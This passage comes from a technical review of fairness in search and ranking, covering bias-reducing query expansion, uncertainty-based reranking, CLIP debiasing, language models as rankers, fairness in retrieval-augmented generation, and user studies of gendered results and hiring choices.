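For MS MARCO, the limit is far too weak to predict how much relevance is lost. About one candidate in 200 is marked relevant. If 1% of gendered passages and 0.4% of neutral ones were marked, the limit would be 0.006, and a classifier that rejected every passage would have error rates totalling only 0.014 across the two groups. A ranker could move the marked passage from first place to twentieth and lose all of that query's MRR with almost no change in classification error. The theorem still gives a reason to expect some loss from group-blind text rankers.

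The limit applies to any method that produces equal rates, not just adversarial training. Reordering a finished list so that both groups get the same share of the top 30 would leave out the same five suitable men.

### Lower bias with no measurable loss

A trade-off between fairness and relevance is unavoidable only for a ranker that is already as good as it can be. Other rankers may have bias that does not improve relevance. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval*, looked for such bias in query expansion, which searches once, adds informative words from the top documents to the query, and searches again. They ran every search with BM25, which is not a neural ranker.

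For the query "symptoms of heart attack", ordinary expansion added "women", among other words. Their version first reorders the initial results by

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Rel}(d)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Bias}(d)$$

and takes the extra words from the ten documents that are now on top. For the heart attack query, it left out "women" and added "stroke" and "sudden".

They tested this on four TREC collections, with 100 to 250 queries each. Mean average precision, a relevance measure that is higher when all the relevant documents rank near the top, didn't change significantly on any of them. Term-frequency ARaB fell by 30% to 54% compared with ordinary expansion. The LIWC measure, which wasn't used to choose the words, fell by 24% to 43%. The results were also less skewed than those of BM25 without expansion, so the method did more than remove the bias that expansion had added.

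Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that fairness and relevance are compatible, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that some gendered expansion words add bias without helping to find relevant documents. They didn't restrict the test to queries for which neutral results are desirable. Someone worried about a heart attack, for example, might well benefit from a page on how symptoms differ in women. Stronger settings can also overcorrect. At $\lambda=0.5$, the reported reduction in bias on one collection was 122%, which means the skew had reversed.

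Neural rankers also seem to have some bias that can be removed with little loss of relevance, since a mild version of AdvBert made results more neutral with almost no change in MRR. It is harder to tell how removing more bias after that would affect relevance.

### Reordering where the ranker is uncertain

Heuss and colleagues propose moving a gendered passage down only where the ranker isn't sure that it deserves its place. Their method, PUFR (predictive uncertainty-based fair ranking), treats each score as an estimate with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It then adjusts the scores and sorts again:

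$$\tilde\mu=\begin{cases}\mu+\alpha\,\sigma & \text{if the passage is fully neutral}\\ \mu-\alpha\,\sigma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Another rule preserves the original order among neutral passages and among gendered ones. The single control parameter $\alpha$ sets how many standard deviations a score may move. (It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the scoring theorem.) Suppose the governor passage with "he" scores 2.0, a neutral passage scores 1.7, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\alpha=1$ the scores become 1.9 and 1.8, so the order stays the same. At $\alpha=2$ they become 1.8 and 1.9, and the neutral passage moves ahead.

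Heuss and colleagues estimate a standard deviation for each passage's score, which an ordinary ranker doesn't output, by treating the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain. They draw many slightly different versions of that layer, score the passage with each, and measure the spread of the scores. This works on a trained ranker without retraining it. When scores were allowed to move by one standard deviation, most passages in the top ten could swap places with at least six others.

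The experiments used BERT-Mini and the 215 sensitive queries. The untreated ranker had an NDCG of 0.32 over the top 100 results and an NFaiRR of 0.858 over the top ten. The table shows the best NFaiRR that each method reached while giving up no more than 0.01 or 0.02 of that NDCG. (As printed, their NFaiRR weights passages by 1 divided by the position, so the values aren't strictly comparable with those in other papers.)

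| Method | When it acts | NFaiRR, NDCG at least 0.31 | NFaiRR, NDCG at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFR | After training | 0.938 | 0.970 |
| CODER | During training | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Convex optimisation | After training | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| FA\*IR | After training | 0.898 | 0.944 |

AdvBert missed both limits, with an NDCG of 0.26 and an NFaiRR of 0.91. Convex optimisation here finds the most relevant order that reaches a fixed NFaiRR for each query, and FA\*IR treats fully neutral passages as the protected group. PUFR's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. PUFR was also the fastest reordering method, taking 0.014 seconds per query compared with 0.058 for FA\*IR and 0.123 for convex optimisation.

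The uncertainty estimates may have little to do with this success. When Heuss and colleagues replaced every $\sigma$ with the same average value, the results for the top ten hardly changed, and only the top 100 showed a clear benefit from individual estimates. In the top ten, PUFR therefore does little more than give every neutral passage a fixed bonus. This is close to what follows from the formula for neutrality, so it isn't surprising that it works. The 0.970 in the table also needed $\alpha=7$. A shift of seven standard deviations is far outside any reasonable doubt about a score, and Heuss and colleagues recommend keeping $\alpha$ below about 4.

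The comparison with training-time methods is also incomplete. CODER starts from a different network, and at the looser limit its NDCG over the top ten was slightly higher than PUFR's (0.24 against 0.23). The comparison omits the strongest training-time method, which trains BERT-Mini with gendered passages as wrong answers. That method had reached an NFaiRR of 0.968 on the same 215 queries and lowered MRR by only 2%. PUFR therefore beats the two training-time methods it was tested against, but it may not beat the best one available.

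### Training or reordering

The best argument for training fairness into a ranker is that the engine needs no extra step and no group labels at search time. This matters very little when the goal is neutral text, because an engine can count the gendered words in each passage once, store the result, and add a bonus to the score before it sorts. The argument is much stronger when the results are people, because group labels may be missing or illegal to use, and reordering with labels guessed from names can make the results less fair.

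Adjusting a finished model doesn't always require group labels at search time, however. *FRAPPE* (2023) describes a small add-on trained to correct a finished model's predictions. In tests outside ranking, the add-on matched the trade-offs of fairness training without using group labels when making predictions. There is a theoretical reason to expect otherwise, because a step that uses only a model's output can't recover information the model has discarded.

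The best argument for reordering is that an operator can change its strength at any time. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) points out that methods that build fairness into training generally have to retrain when the fairness criterion changes. The gates that Masoudian and colleagues built are a partial exception, because an operator can adjust how strongly they act at search time. At a setting of 0.4, NFaiRR rose from 0.903 to 0.917 and MRR fell from 0.234 to 0.227. But to switch from gender to political neutrality, the operator would have to train new gates, whereas reordering would need only a new neutrality score for each passage.

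Broader comparisons tend to favour reordering after training, but few are well matched. *FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that reordering gave fairer game recommendations than training for fairness did. Scores for the share going to the worst-off game categories were 0.18 to 0.40 with reordering and 0.02 to 0.07 with training. However, the two sets of methods started from different recommenders, and all ran on default settings. Relevance can't be compared because, for reordering, it was measured against the original list instead of what users chose.

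In classification, *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that corrections after training gave better trade-offs than changes to the data or the training. Its models learned from synthetic records designed to protect people's privacy, which may have put training-time methods at a particular disadvantage. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) examines the results of correcting the most accurate classifier's decisions after training. On some of its datasets, that classifier was itself built with a fairness method, so the two approaches can be combined.

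Whether building fairness in beats reordering afterwards can depend on which kind of unfairness matters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reconstructs rankings from comparisons between pairs of people. Reordering them afterwards with FA\*IR gave a lower overall error than a version of PageRank with fairness built in, but it left one group's ranking less accurate than the other's, so the built-in method may still be preferable.

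The choice of fairness formula can also change which method scores as fairer. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) scores recommenders using an inequality index with an adjustable sensitivity setting. In several comparisons between a method that acts during training and one that acts afterwards, changing only this setting reversed their order. Most of these reversals recurred when the researchers repeated the runs.

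## Tests on image search and on language models used as rankers

Most fairness training for text search has used small BERT rankers and English passages from MS MARCO. Image search and ranking with large language models are harder tests because the models are bigger and search engine developers usually use them ready-made. Researchers have therefore tended to retrain only a small part of the model, or to leave it unchanged and correct its results.

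### Pruning and resampling for image search

Image search often relies on CLIP, a dual encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. One encoder handles queries and the other handles images.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tested CLIP on two collections of captioned photographs, MS-COCO and Flickr30K. They used the captions as queries and made them neutral, so that "a little girl" became "a little child". The original captions also told them whether a photograph showed only men, only women, or neither of these. If the top $K$ results contain $N_m$ photographs of men and $N_f$ of women, the bias for the query is

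$$\Delta_K=\frac{N_m-N_f}{N_m+N_f}$$

and Bias@K is the average over all queries. For "a person is cooking", only two of CLIP's top ten photographs showed women. If the other eight all showed men, the bias is 0.6. Because the measure has a sign, queries that lean male and queries that lean female cancel out, as they do in ARaB.

Their first remedy, FairSample, changes the training examples for SCAN, an older image search model. SCAN trains with a pairwise loss that compares a right photograph with a wrong one. For gender-neutral queries, FairSample draws the wrong photograph equally often from pictures of men and pictures of women. On Flickr30K, this lowered Bias@10 from 0.396 to 0.354, which means men's share of the gendered results fell from about 70% to 68%. The right photograph came first for 35.8% of queries, down from 41.4%.

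It isn't clear why balanced sampling should help. If two-thirds of the right photographs and two-thirds of the wrong ones show men, gender doesn't predict relevance. Balancing only the wrong ones makes men more common among the right photographs than among the wrong ones, which should teach the model to favour men. SCAN normally trains on the wrong photographs that are hardest to tell from the right ones. FairSample replaces some of these with random ones, so the small improvement may come from that change rather than from the gender balance.

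The second remedy needs no training. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information about gender each of the roughly 500 numbers in CLIP's image vectors contains, and deleted the 100 with the most from both the image and the query vectors. On Flickr30K, Bias@10 fell from 0.359 to 0.295, and the share of queries with the right photograph in the top ten fell from 93.6% to 91.3%. Deleting more numbers made the search much less accurate. On MS-COCO, that share was 86.0% with 100 numbers deleted and 34.2% with 400 deleted.

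### Adversarial prompts for CLIP

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only two extra tokens, which the engine places in front of every query. These tokens are vectors that needn't correspond to any word. An adversary predicts the gender of the face in an image from the image's similarity scores for ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a criminal person", and the tokens are trained to make it fail. This adversary uses the scores that determine the ranking, whereas AdvBert's uses the ranker's internal vector. A second loss, on ordinary photo-caption pairs, stops the tokens from making all the scores alike.

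They measured bias with MaxSkew, which divides the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 faces by the share it should have, then takes the logarithm. An untreated score of 0.233 means this group had about 1.26 times the share it should have. The table also gives the percentage of Flickr captions for which the right photograph was in the top five.

| CLIP version | MaxSkew | Right photograph in top five |
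|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Pruned vectors, mildest setting | 0.122 | 82.6% |
| Prompt trained against the adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Prompt trained on captions only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Prompt trained on both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

The full method halved the skew. Removing the bias lowered the search score by about two percentage points compared with caption training alone, which had raised it to 90.6%. The full method still appears to have improved search, but the caption training used photographs from Flickr, which was also the source of the test photographs.

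The prompts also worked less well on other data. When Berg and colleagues trained them on the FairFace set of faces and tested them on another set, UTKFace, MaxSkew fell by 37%, but a second measure that covers the whole ranking got 17% worse. Training on gender did reduce racial skew on FairFace by 40%.

### Balancing the results at search time

All of these methods are meant to make CLIP's scores independent of gender. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such scores can't produce a balanced page of results if the collection is unbalanced. If 70% of the photographs show men, about 70% of the results for every query will too. Adversarial training of text rankers has the same limitation.

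Their alternative leaves CLIP unchanged and balances its results. A classifier labels each photograph as showing a man, showing a woman or unclear. The algorithm then averages the scores of the highest-scoring remaining photographs of a man and of a woman. If that average is higher than the score of the best remaining unclear photograph, it adds the pair to the results; otherwise, it adds the unclear one. For example, if the man's photograph scores 0.30, the woman's 0.26 and the unclear one 0.27, the algorithm adds the pair, which averages 0.28.

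One test collection has Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations, and the other has the top 100 for each of 96 occupations. Bias here is the absolute difference between the two groups' counts in the top 100, divided by 100, so opposite skews no longer cancel. The number after the slash is recall, the percentage of Google's images for that occupation that the model found.

| Method | 45 occupations, gender | 96 occupations, gender | 96 occupations, skin tone |
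|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.623 / 58.3 | 0.357 / 46.2 | 0.500 / 46.2 |
| Pruned vectors | 0.377 / 47.0 | 0.254 / 42.2 | 0.410 / 42.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.232 / 44.0 | 0.260 / 37.8 | 0.488 / 43.3 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.637 / 59.3 | 0.356 / 46.2 | 0.495 / 50.2 |
| Balancing, trained classifier | 0.140 / 50.3 | 0.117 / 42.1 | 0.096 / 37.9 |
| Balancing, human labels | 0 / 49.1 | 0 / 42.4 | 0 / 41.3 |

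Berg and colleagues' prompts had no effect on gender bias in occupation searches. They were trained on adjectives and cropped faces, which were probably too different from queries such as "engineer" and photographs of people at work. Balancing gave the lowest bias throughout and, for gender, kept at least about as much recall as pruning.

The test itself causes some of the lost recall. If 80 of Google's 100 images for an occupation show men, a balanced page of 100 can include at most 50 of them plus the 20 that show women, so recall can't exceed 70%, however good the model is. The argument about unbalanced collections also doesn't fit all the results. Kong and colleagues give the first collection's bias as about 0.4, but adversarial training reduced bias to 0.232, so either the training overcorrected or the collection is less skewed than they state.

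Balancing also made the top result less accurate on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. It cut Bias@10 from 0.359 to 0.164 and hardly changed how often the right photograph was in the top ten, but the share of queries for which the right photograph came first fell from 67% to 41%. Each caption describes one particular photograph, and alternating between men and women in the results often pushes that photograph down.

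Recent work still mostly corrects models after they have been trained. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) challenges the assumption behind pruning, that gender is stored in particular numbers of the vector. Suppose a photograph of a man has the vector (3, 1) and a similar one of a woman has (1, 3). Deleting the first number leaves 1 for the man and 3 for the woman, so the two can still be told apart. Removing the direction in which the vectors differ turns both into (2, 2), which keeps what they have in common. However, a similar method applied to word vectors left much of the gender information in place.

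*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* measures fairness by comparing each group's share of the top 100 photographs with its share of the collection. A model that returns 70% men from a collection with 70% men is perfectly fair on this measure but has a bias of 0.4 on Kong and colleagues' measure, so comparing the two papers' scores doesn't show which method is better.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) computes its correction from a formula instead of training it. Its tests replace the usual face collections with captioned photographs, which are closer to real image search. On one set of photographs, it combines gender with skin tone. The combination matters because a page of results can be balanced by gender and by skin tone and still contain no women with dark skin.

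### Language models as rankers

The main source of test data for language models that rank text is the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a public evaluation that used Wikipedia articles in 2021 and 2022. Its imagined users are editors who coordinate a WikiProject, a group that looks after the articles on one subject. An article counts as relevant if the project has tagged it. The organisers also provide attributes such as the gender of a biography's subject and the part of the world an article is about, so researchers don't have to infer the groups from pronouns.

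In *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues used these data to compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b with two older neural rankers. In the list-wise test, each model sorted 200 articles per query. The fairness score was the average exposure of articles about women divided by that of articles about men, so a score of 1 meant equal exposure. All six rankers scored between 0.96 and 1.03. The same ratio for articles about non-Europeans and Europeans ranged from 0.93 to 1.04.

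The language models ranked the articles by title alone, while the older rankers used the text. This difference probably explains much of the language models' lower precision. A title such as a person's name also contains less information that could bias the ranking than a full biography does.

In another version of the test, the prompt described the users as "female" or "male" coordinators. MonoT5, one of the older rankers, gave articles about women 1.94 times the exposure of articles about men for female users, and 0.78 times for male users. GPT-4's ratios differed less, at 1.26 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues treat such shifts as unfair, but a ranker that matches texts may match "female" as part of the topic. *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (2023) avoids some of this ambiguity by also changing traits that only hint at the user's group, such as a name, and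 checking whether the ranking stays the same.

The results of the pairwise test were less favourable. The researchers gave each model one article about a woman and one about a man, either both relevant or both irrelevant, and asked it to rank them. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the articles the second time. The table shows how often the models ranked the woman's article first relative to the man's.

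| Model | Both relevant | Both irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Llama2-13b | 1.87 | 3.16 |

Llama2 preferred women and Mistral preferred men, although both had looked nearly balanced in the list-wise test. For relevant pairs, GPT-4 put the woman first in 25% of cases and the man first in 23%. In the remaining 52%, its answer presumably changed when the order was reversed, so position influenced GPT-4 far more than gender did.

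Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral on about 140,000 pairs for each dataset, with equally many answers in favour of each group. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. On held-out queries, the ratios moved closer to 1. The model also gave the same answer less often when the order was reversed, which they count as a gain for fairness. But the model may instead have learned to guess. A ranker that always picks the first article would have a perfect ratio but be useless. The paper doesn't report how well the fine-tuned model ranks by relevance, so the test can't rule out guessing.

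These models are several generations old. In a newer audit, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, compared three rerankers that write out their reasoning before they judge a document with three that don't. The largest had 8 billion parameters. Each reordered the top 500 articles from a first search. The fairness measure, AWRF (attention-weighted rank fairness), is

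$$\mathrm{AWRF}=1-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{exposure each group gets},\ \text{target exposure})$$

where $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. The target combines the groups' shares among relevant articles with their shares of the world's population.

AWRF for the top ten stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 for every reranker and every first search, while relevance ranged from an NDCG of 0.247 to a perfect 1.000. Rewriting keyword lists as natural questions more than doubled BM25's NDCG, from 0.247 to 0.540, but AWRF barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.336. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither helps nor harms fairness, and that rerankers preserve the fairness of the first search.

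The measure may not be sensitive enough to support that conclusion. The overall score seems to compare combinations of all eight attributes, including gender, occupation, geography and an article's age. Even with two values per attribute, there would be 256 combinations, and ten articles could cover at most ten of them. Every ranking would then fall far short of the target, and all scores would be low and similar. The equivalence test also allowed differences of up to 0.05, more than twice the range of the scores.

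The results for single attributes are more informative. When the first search already returned mostly relevant articles, Rank1, a reasoning model, had an AWRF of 0.94 for gender and 0.83 for the geography of the subject. The other rerankers also did worst on geography, perhaps because it often isn't obvious from an article's text. AWRF can be high even when exposure is far from the target. If the target were an even split and men received 80% of the exposure, AWRF would be 0.93.

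None of the six rerankers had any fairness training, so the audit doesn't test whether such training works on models of this size.

### Retrieval for generated answers

Many people now read answers that a language model writes from search results instead of reading the results themselves. In this set-up, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a ranker selects a few documents and the model answers from them. A document just below the cutoff gets no exposure, and even a fair selection can lead to a one-sided answer.

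Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained rerankers on the answers themselves. They used questions with several people as correct answers and offered the model one man and one woman, both correct, so the right reply was "both". The disparity is the percentage of replies that name only the man minus the percentage that name only the woman.

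The disparity averaged almost exactly zero over nine topics, but only because disparities in opposite directions cancelled out. For instance, the system favoured men on actors and filmmakers and women on human rights. The average size of the disparity within a topic was 1.7 percentage points.

To correct each topic separately, the researchers showed the model one retrieved document at a time and sampled five replies. Suppose a topic favours men. If one document leads the model to name the woman in four of five replies and another leads it to name the man in all five, the first document should rank higher. The reranker learns this with a smooth pairwise loss,

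$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(d_c)-s(d_r))}}$$

where $d_c$ is the preferred document and $d_r$ the other. A second term keeps the scores close to their original values. The documents need no gender labels, because the model's replies reveal whom each one supports.

The table gives the average gap within topics, in percentage points, on RoMQA questions, which supplied the training data, and on questions made from the TREC track.

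| Method | RoMQA | TREC |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness treatment | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Five documents balanced by gender | 1.93 | 1.12 |
| Fine-tuned first-stage retriever | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuned retriever for each topic | 1.18 | – |
| One fine-tuned reranker for all topics | 1.75 | – |
| Fine-tuned reranker for each topic | 0.83 | 0.94 |

A single reranker failed because it pushed every topic in the direction that most of them needed. Separate rerankers cut the gap by 51% and 40% without lowering the share of correct replies. However, the absolute gain was less than one reply in a hundred, and an operator has to know each question's topic in advance. When the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated the answers, the gap was wider at first and fell by a third, from 3.0 to 2.0 points.

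Balancing the documents by gender made the gap on RoMQA slightly worse. Park and colleagues suggest that the balancing mostly swapped in documents about people other than the two candidates. The answers also did not always favour the same gender as the ranker. On eight of the nine RoMQA topics, the ranker found the woman's article more often than the man's, but the answers favoured the man on four topics. Park and colleagues report that another team found that retrieval can bias a fair model's answers even after every biased document has been removed from the collection.

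Neutral retrieval may not produce neutral answers if the model that writes them is itself biased. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) fine-tuned embedders (dual encoders) to different levels of bias and connected them to six language models. The bias of the answers rose linearly with the embedder's bias $E$, so it is roughly $a+bE$, which is zero at $E=-a/b$. For a model with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$ (invented numbers), the embedder would need a bias of −0.4. The embedders that neutralised the answers were mostly biased in the opposite direction to the language model. The answers were highly sensitive to gender bias in retrieval and less sensitive to political bias.

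Deliberately biased retrieval has three drawbacks. Anyone who reads the sources would see a skewed selection, and a different language model would need a different embedder. Applying the same reverse bias to every question would also worsen the bias on some topics, because the topic results show that some already lean the other way.

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, studied fairness between individual sources instead of social groups. If four shoe companies have equally useful pages and the system always uses the same two, the other two never appear in an answer. To avoid this, they randomised the selection with Plackett–Luce sampling. They measured expected exposure, counting a document as useful if it improved the model's answer. Across twelve systems and seven tasks, fairer selection generally lowered answer quality slightly, though some randomised systems beat the fixed ranking.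 The answers also credited their sources more evenly.

Equalising exposure between men and women may cause a larger loss of quality. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini for role models in various fields, using biographies from the TREC track. Standard retrieval gave women 12.5% of the exposure, although half of the biographies were about women. Steering the random selection towards equal exposure raised this to 52%, and women made up 63% of the people cited. But the share of people the model cited correctly from its sources fell from 86.5% to 61%. A simpler rule, which aimed for equal numbers of men and women, kept that share at 87.5% but gave women only 29% of the exposure. The study was small, with 80 trials per method and one language model, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

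### Training methods tried on larger models

Researchers have extended adversarial training from text rankers to CLIP, but none of these studies applied it to a language-model ranker. Rebalanced examples gave modest results on image search and unclear results on Mistral. The pairwise approach has changed the most in these new settings, since Park and colleagues replaced the count of gendered words with the effect a document has on the answer.

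No study here trained CLIP or a language-model ranker with the bias-aware loss, CODER's neutrality loss, an exposure penalty such as DELTR's, or PL-Rank. Kim and Diaz randomised finished rankings without training the ranker for it. Trying a list-wise loss would take less compute with CLIP than with a language-model ranker, because CLIP's image vectors can stay fixed during training, as CODER's passage vectors do.

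## Evidence from users and deployed services

A better fairness score matters to people only if the new ranking changes what they believe or whom they choose. Benchmark experiments can't show whether it does, because nobody reads or acts on the rankings. The evidence comes from experiments with paid participants and from LinkedIn, which has published details of some of the rankers it runs.

### Image results and hiring choices

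Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*) searched Google Images for "person" in local languages, from 37 countries in the first round and 52 in the second. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, and about half for Iceland and Finland. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have a higher share of men in their results.

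The researchers then made mock results pages with similar proportions. They used four jobs that participants were unlikely to know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, saw a page of photographs and answered again. In two of the three experiments, they also chose between a male and a female applicant for each job.

| Participants | Pages compared | Result |
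|---|---|---|
| 130 | 90% men or 50% men | Male-dominated pages led people to expect and choose men; balanced pages removed this preference |
| 137 | 90% men or 70% women | Beliefs followed the majority on the page; no hiring choice |
| 128 | 90% men or 70% women | Beliefs and hiring choices both followed the majority |

In the last experiment, the regression coefficient for choosing the woman was 0.33 (standard error 0.04), which is consistent with a difference of about 33 percentage points between the two kinds of page.

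An effect this large is unlikely in ordinary hiring. Participants knew almost nothing about the jobs, saw only a photograph of each applicant and chose soon after viewing the page. They also answered the same questions before and after, which may have revealed the purpose of the study. *Representativeness and face-ism* reports that an earlier experiment with real occupations shifted people's estimates of the gender split by only about 7%.

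The pages in these experiments also differed far more than many rankers' results do before and after fairness training. The share of men changed by 40 or 60 percentage points, whereas balanced sampling for the image search model SCAN changed it by about two. Balancing CLIP's occupation results after the search changed it much more than that, so the experiments give more reason to expect an effect on users from that method. They don't show whether removing a few pronouns from text results would have any effect.

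### Relevance ratings of male and female texts

Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested whether people rate a text as more relevant when the gender it presents fits a stereotype, in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* They took six queries from Grep-BiasIR, each with a relevant and an irrelevant text. Every text had a male and a female version with nearly identical wording. Fifty crowd workers rated each version from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

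The table shows the average ratings for the female and the male version, in that order.

| Query | Stereotype | Relevant text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is considered plus size | Female | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
| How to become CEO | Male | 1.62 / 1.74 | 0.44 / 0.70 |
| When do babies start eating whole food | Female | 1.74 / 1.64 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| What is the IQ of a gifted person | Male | 1.70 / 1.88 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
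| How to easily clean at home | Female | 2.10 / 1.76 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
| How to build muscles | Male | 1.38 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.30 |

For relevant texts, five of the six differences were in the stereotypical direction, but none was statistically significant. Chance alone would put at least five of six in that direction 11% of the time. The largest difference, 0.34 for the cleaning query, had a p-value of 0.053.

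The only significant result (p = 0.048) was for the irrelevant text about body size, and it went against the stereotype. Twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance nearly half the time. Krieg and colleagues conclude that gendered content influences relevance ratings, but acknowledge that their sample is too small for reliable conclusions. With 50 ratings per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 points or more.

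Among the irrelevant texts, the male version got the higher rating for all six queries, by an average of 0.22 points. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. If it holds in larger studies, relevance labels could favour male text even on topics with a female stereotype.

Biased labels might then explain part of the relevance that fairer rankers seem to lose on benchmarks. However, the experiment didn't use Grep-BiasIR's neutral versions, so it can't show whether people find neutral passages as useful as gendered ones. That comparison matters more for a ranker trained to raise NFaiRR.

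### Stereotypes in searchers' own queries

Searchers can also bring stereotypes into their queries. In *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023) asked people to read a short text and write a query to find it. They expected people to mention gender more often when it went against a stereotype, just as people specify that a banana is green but rarely that it is yellow.

The main study had 400 participants in the UK, 214 of them in the control group. In that group, 86% of queries for counter-stereotypical texts mentioned the gender, compared with 43% for stereotypical ones. An earlier pilot with 224 US participants found a smaller difference, 81% against 62%. The main study used only the eight of the pilot's 15 texts that had shown the largest differences, so its result probably overstates the effect for gendered texts in general.

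The paper reports effect sizes (φ, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) of 0.33 for the main study and 0.13 for the pilot. These figures match a calculation that excludes all queries without a gendered word. Including them gives about 0.45 and 0.21.

The result suggests one way a ranker could learn stereotypes from queries that look neutral. On male-stereotyped topics such as becoming a CEO, 66% of queries for texts about men didn't mention gender, compared with 16% of queries for texts about women. If equal numbers of people looked for each kind of text, about four in five of the queries that didn't mention gender would come from people looking for texts about men. A ranker trained on those queries would learn to prefer texts about men.

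But the participants had a gendered text in front of them, and someone who wonders how to become a CEO may have no gender in mind. When the text was neutral, fewer than 2% of control-group queries mentioned a gender. The experiment shows how people describe gendered texts but doesn't measure how often they want them. *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation* (Raj, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) studies the related habit of adding gender terms when rewriting a query.

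Kopeinik and colleagues also gave 186 participants a short text about bias in search engines before the task. This single warning didn't reliably change how people searched. The average gap between counter-stereotypical and stereotypical mentions was 43 percentage points with or without the text. Among men, the gap fell by 11 points, which wasn't quite significant, while among women it rose by 13.

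### Fair rankings in a simulated hiring task

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether a fairer ranking changes whom employers choose. They recruited 1,079 US crowd workers to act as employers and showed them candidates from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. Each participant ranked their top four candidates for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping.

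Every list had seven men and three women, and showed each candidate's number of completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability. The researchers gave all candidates new names to avoid signalling ethnicity. They randomly assigned each worker to see TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a fair order produced by an algorithm developed at LinkedIn.

The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women, who made up 30% of the candidates.

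| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First choice | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving | All four | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | First choice | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | First choice | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order helped women in all three jobs, especially with first choices. Random order produced half to two-thirds of the improvement in first choices, so much of the benefit came simply from moving women up from the bottom of the list.

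Sühr and colleagues conclude that employers' preference for men weakened the effect of fair ranking in moving jobs. Even so, moving had the largest improvement, because women started lowest there. The preference was clearer when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. For moving, participants chose an average of 1.16 of the three minority candidates when these were men and 1.06 when they were women. For event staffing, the averages were 1.06 for men and 1.24 for women. These preferences didn't undo the overall benefit of fair ranking in any of the jobs.

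The candidates' records mattered too. On one list, the women had strong records and already received 49% of all choices for event staffing under TaskRabbit's order. The fair order left this almost unchanged, at 47%. On another list, men and women had similarly short records, but TaskRabbit had placed all three women last. Under the fair order, their share of first choices rose from 1.6% to 8.5% for moving and from 8.1% to 17.5% for shopping. (Each of these figures comes from only about 60 workers.)

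The last list shows that equal exposure does not always lead to equal selection. With the usual logarithmic attention curve, the fair order gave women an average exposure of 0.47 and men 0.45, but women still received much less than 30% of the first choices.

The fair order may also have favoured women more than the researchers intended. They say they set a target of 42% women, to match TaskRabbit's workforce. LinkedIn's algorithm gives each group at least its target share, rounded down, at every point in the list. Where those minimums are already met, it picks the highest-scoring candidate from the groups still below their maximum. With a 42% target, this puts the women in third, fifth and eighth place. The order printed in the paper has them second, fourth and sixth, which is what a 58% target would produce. The improvement might therefore have been smaller with the intended target.

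The researchers also looked for lists with most of the women in the bottom half, which left plenty of room for improvement. Workers saw all ten candidates on one screen, without prices or written reviews, and nobody was hired. In a sample of written explanations, about one in eight workers said they had deliberately balanced men and women. Employers spending their own money might do this less often.

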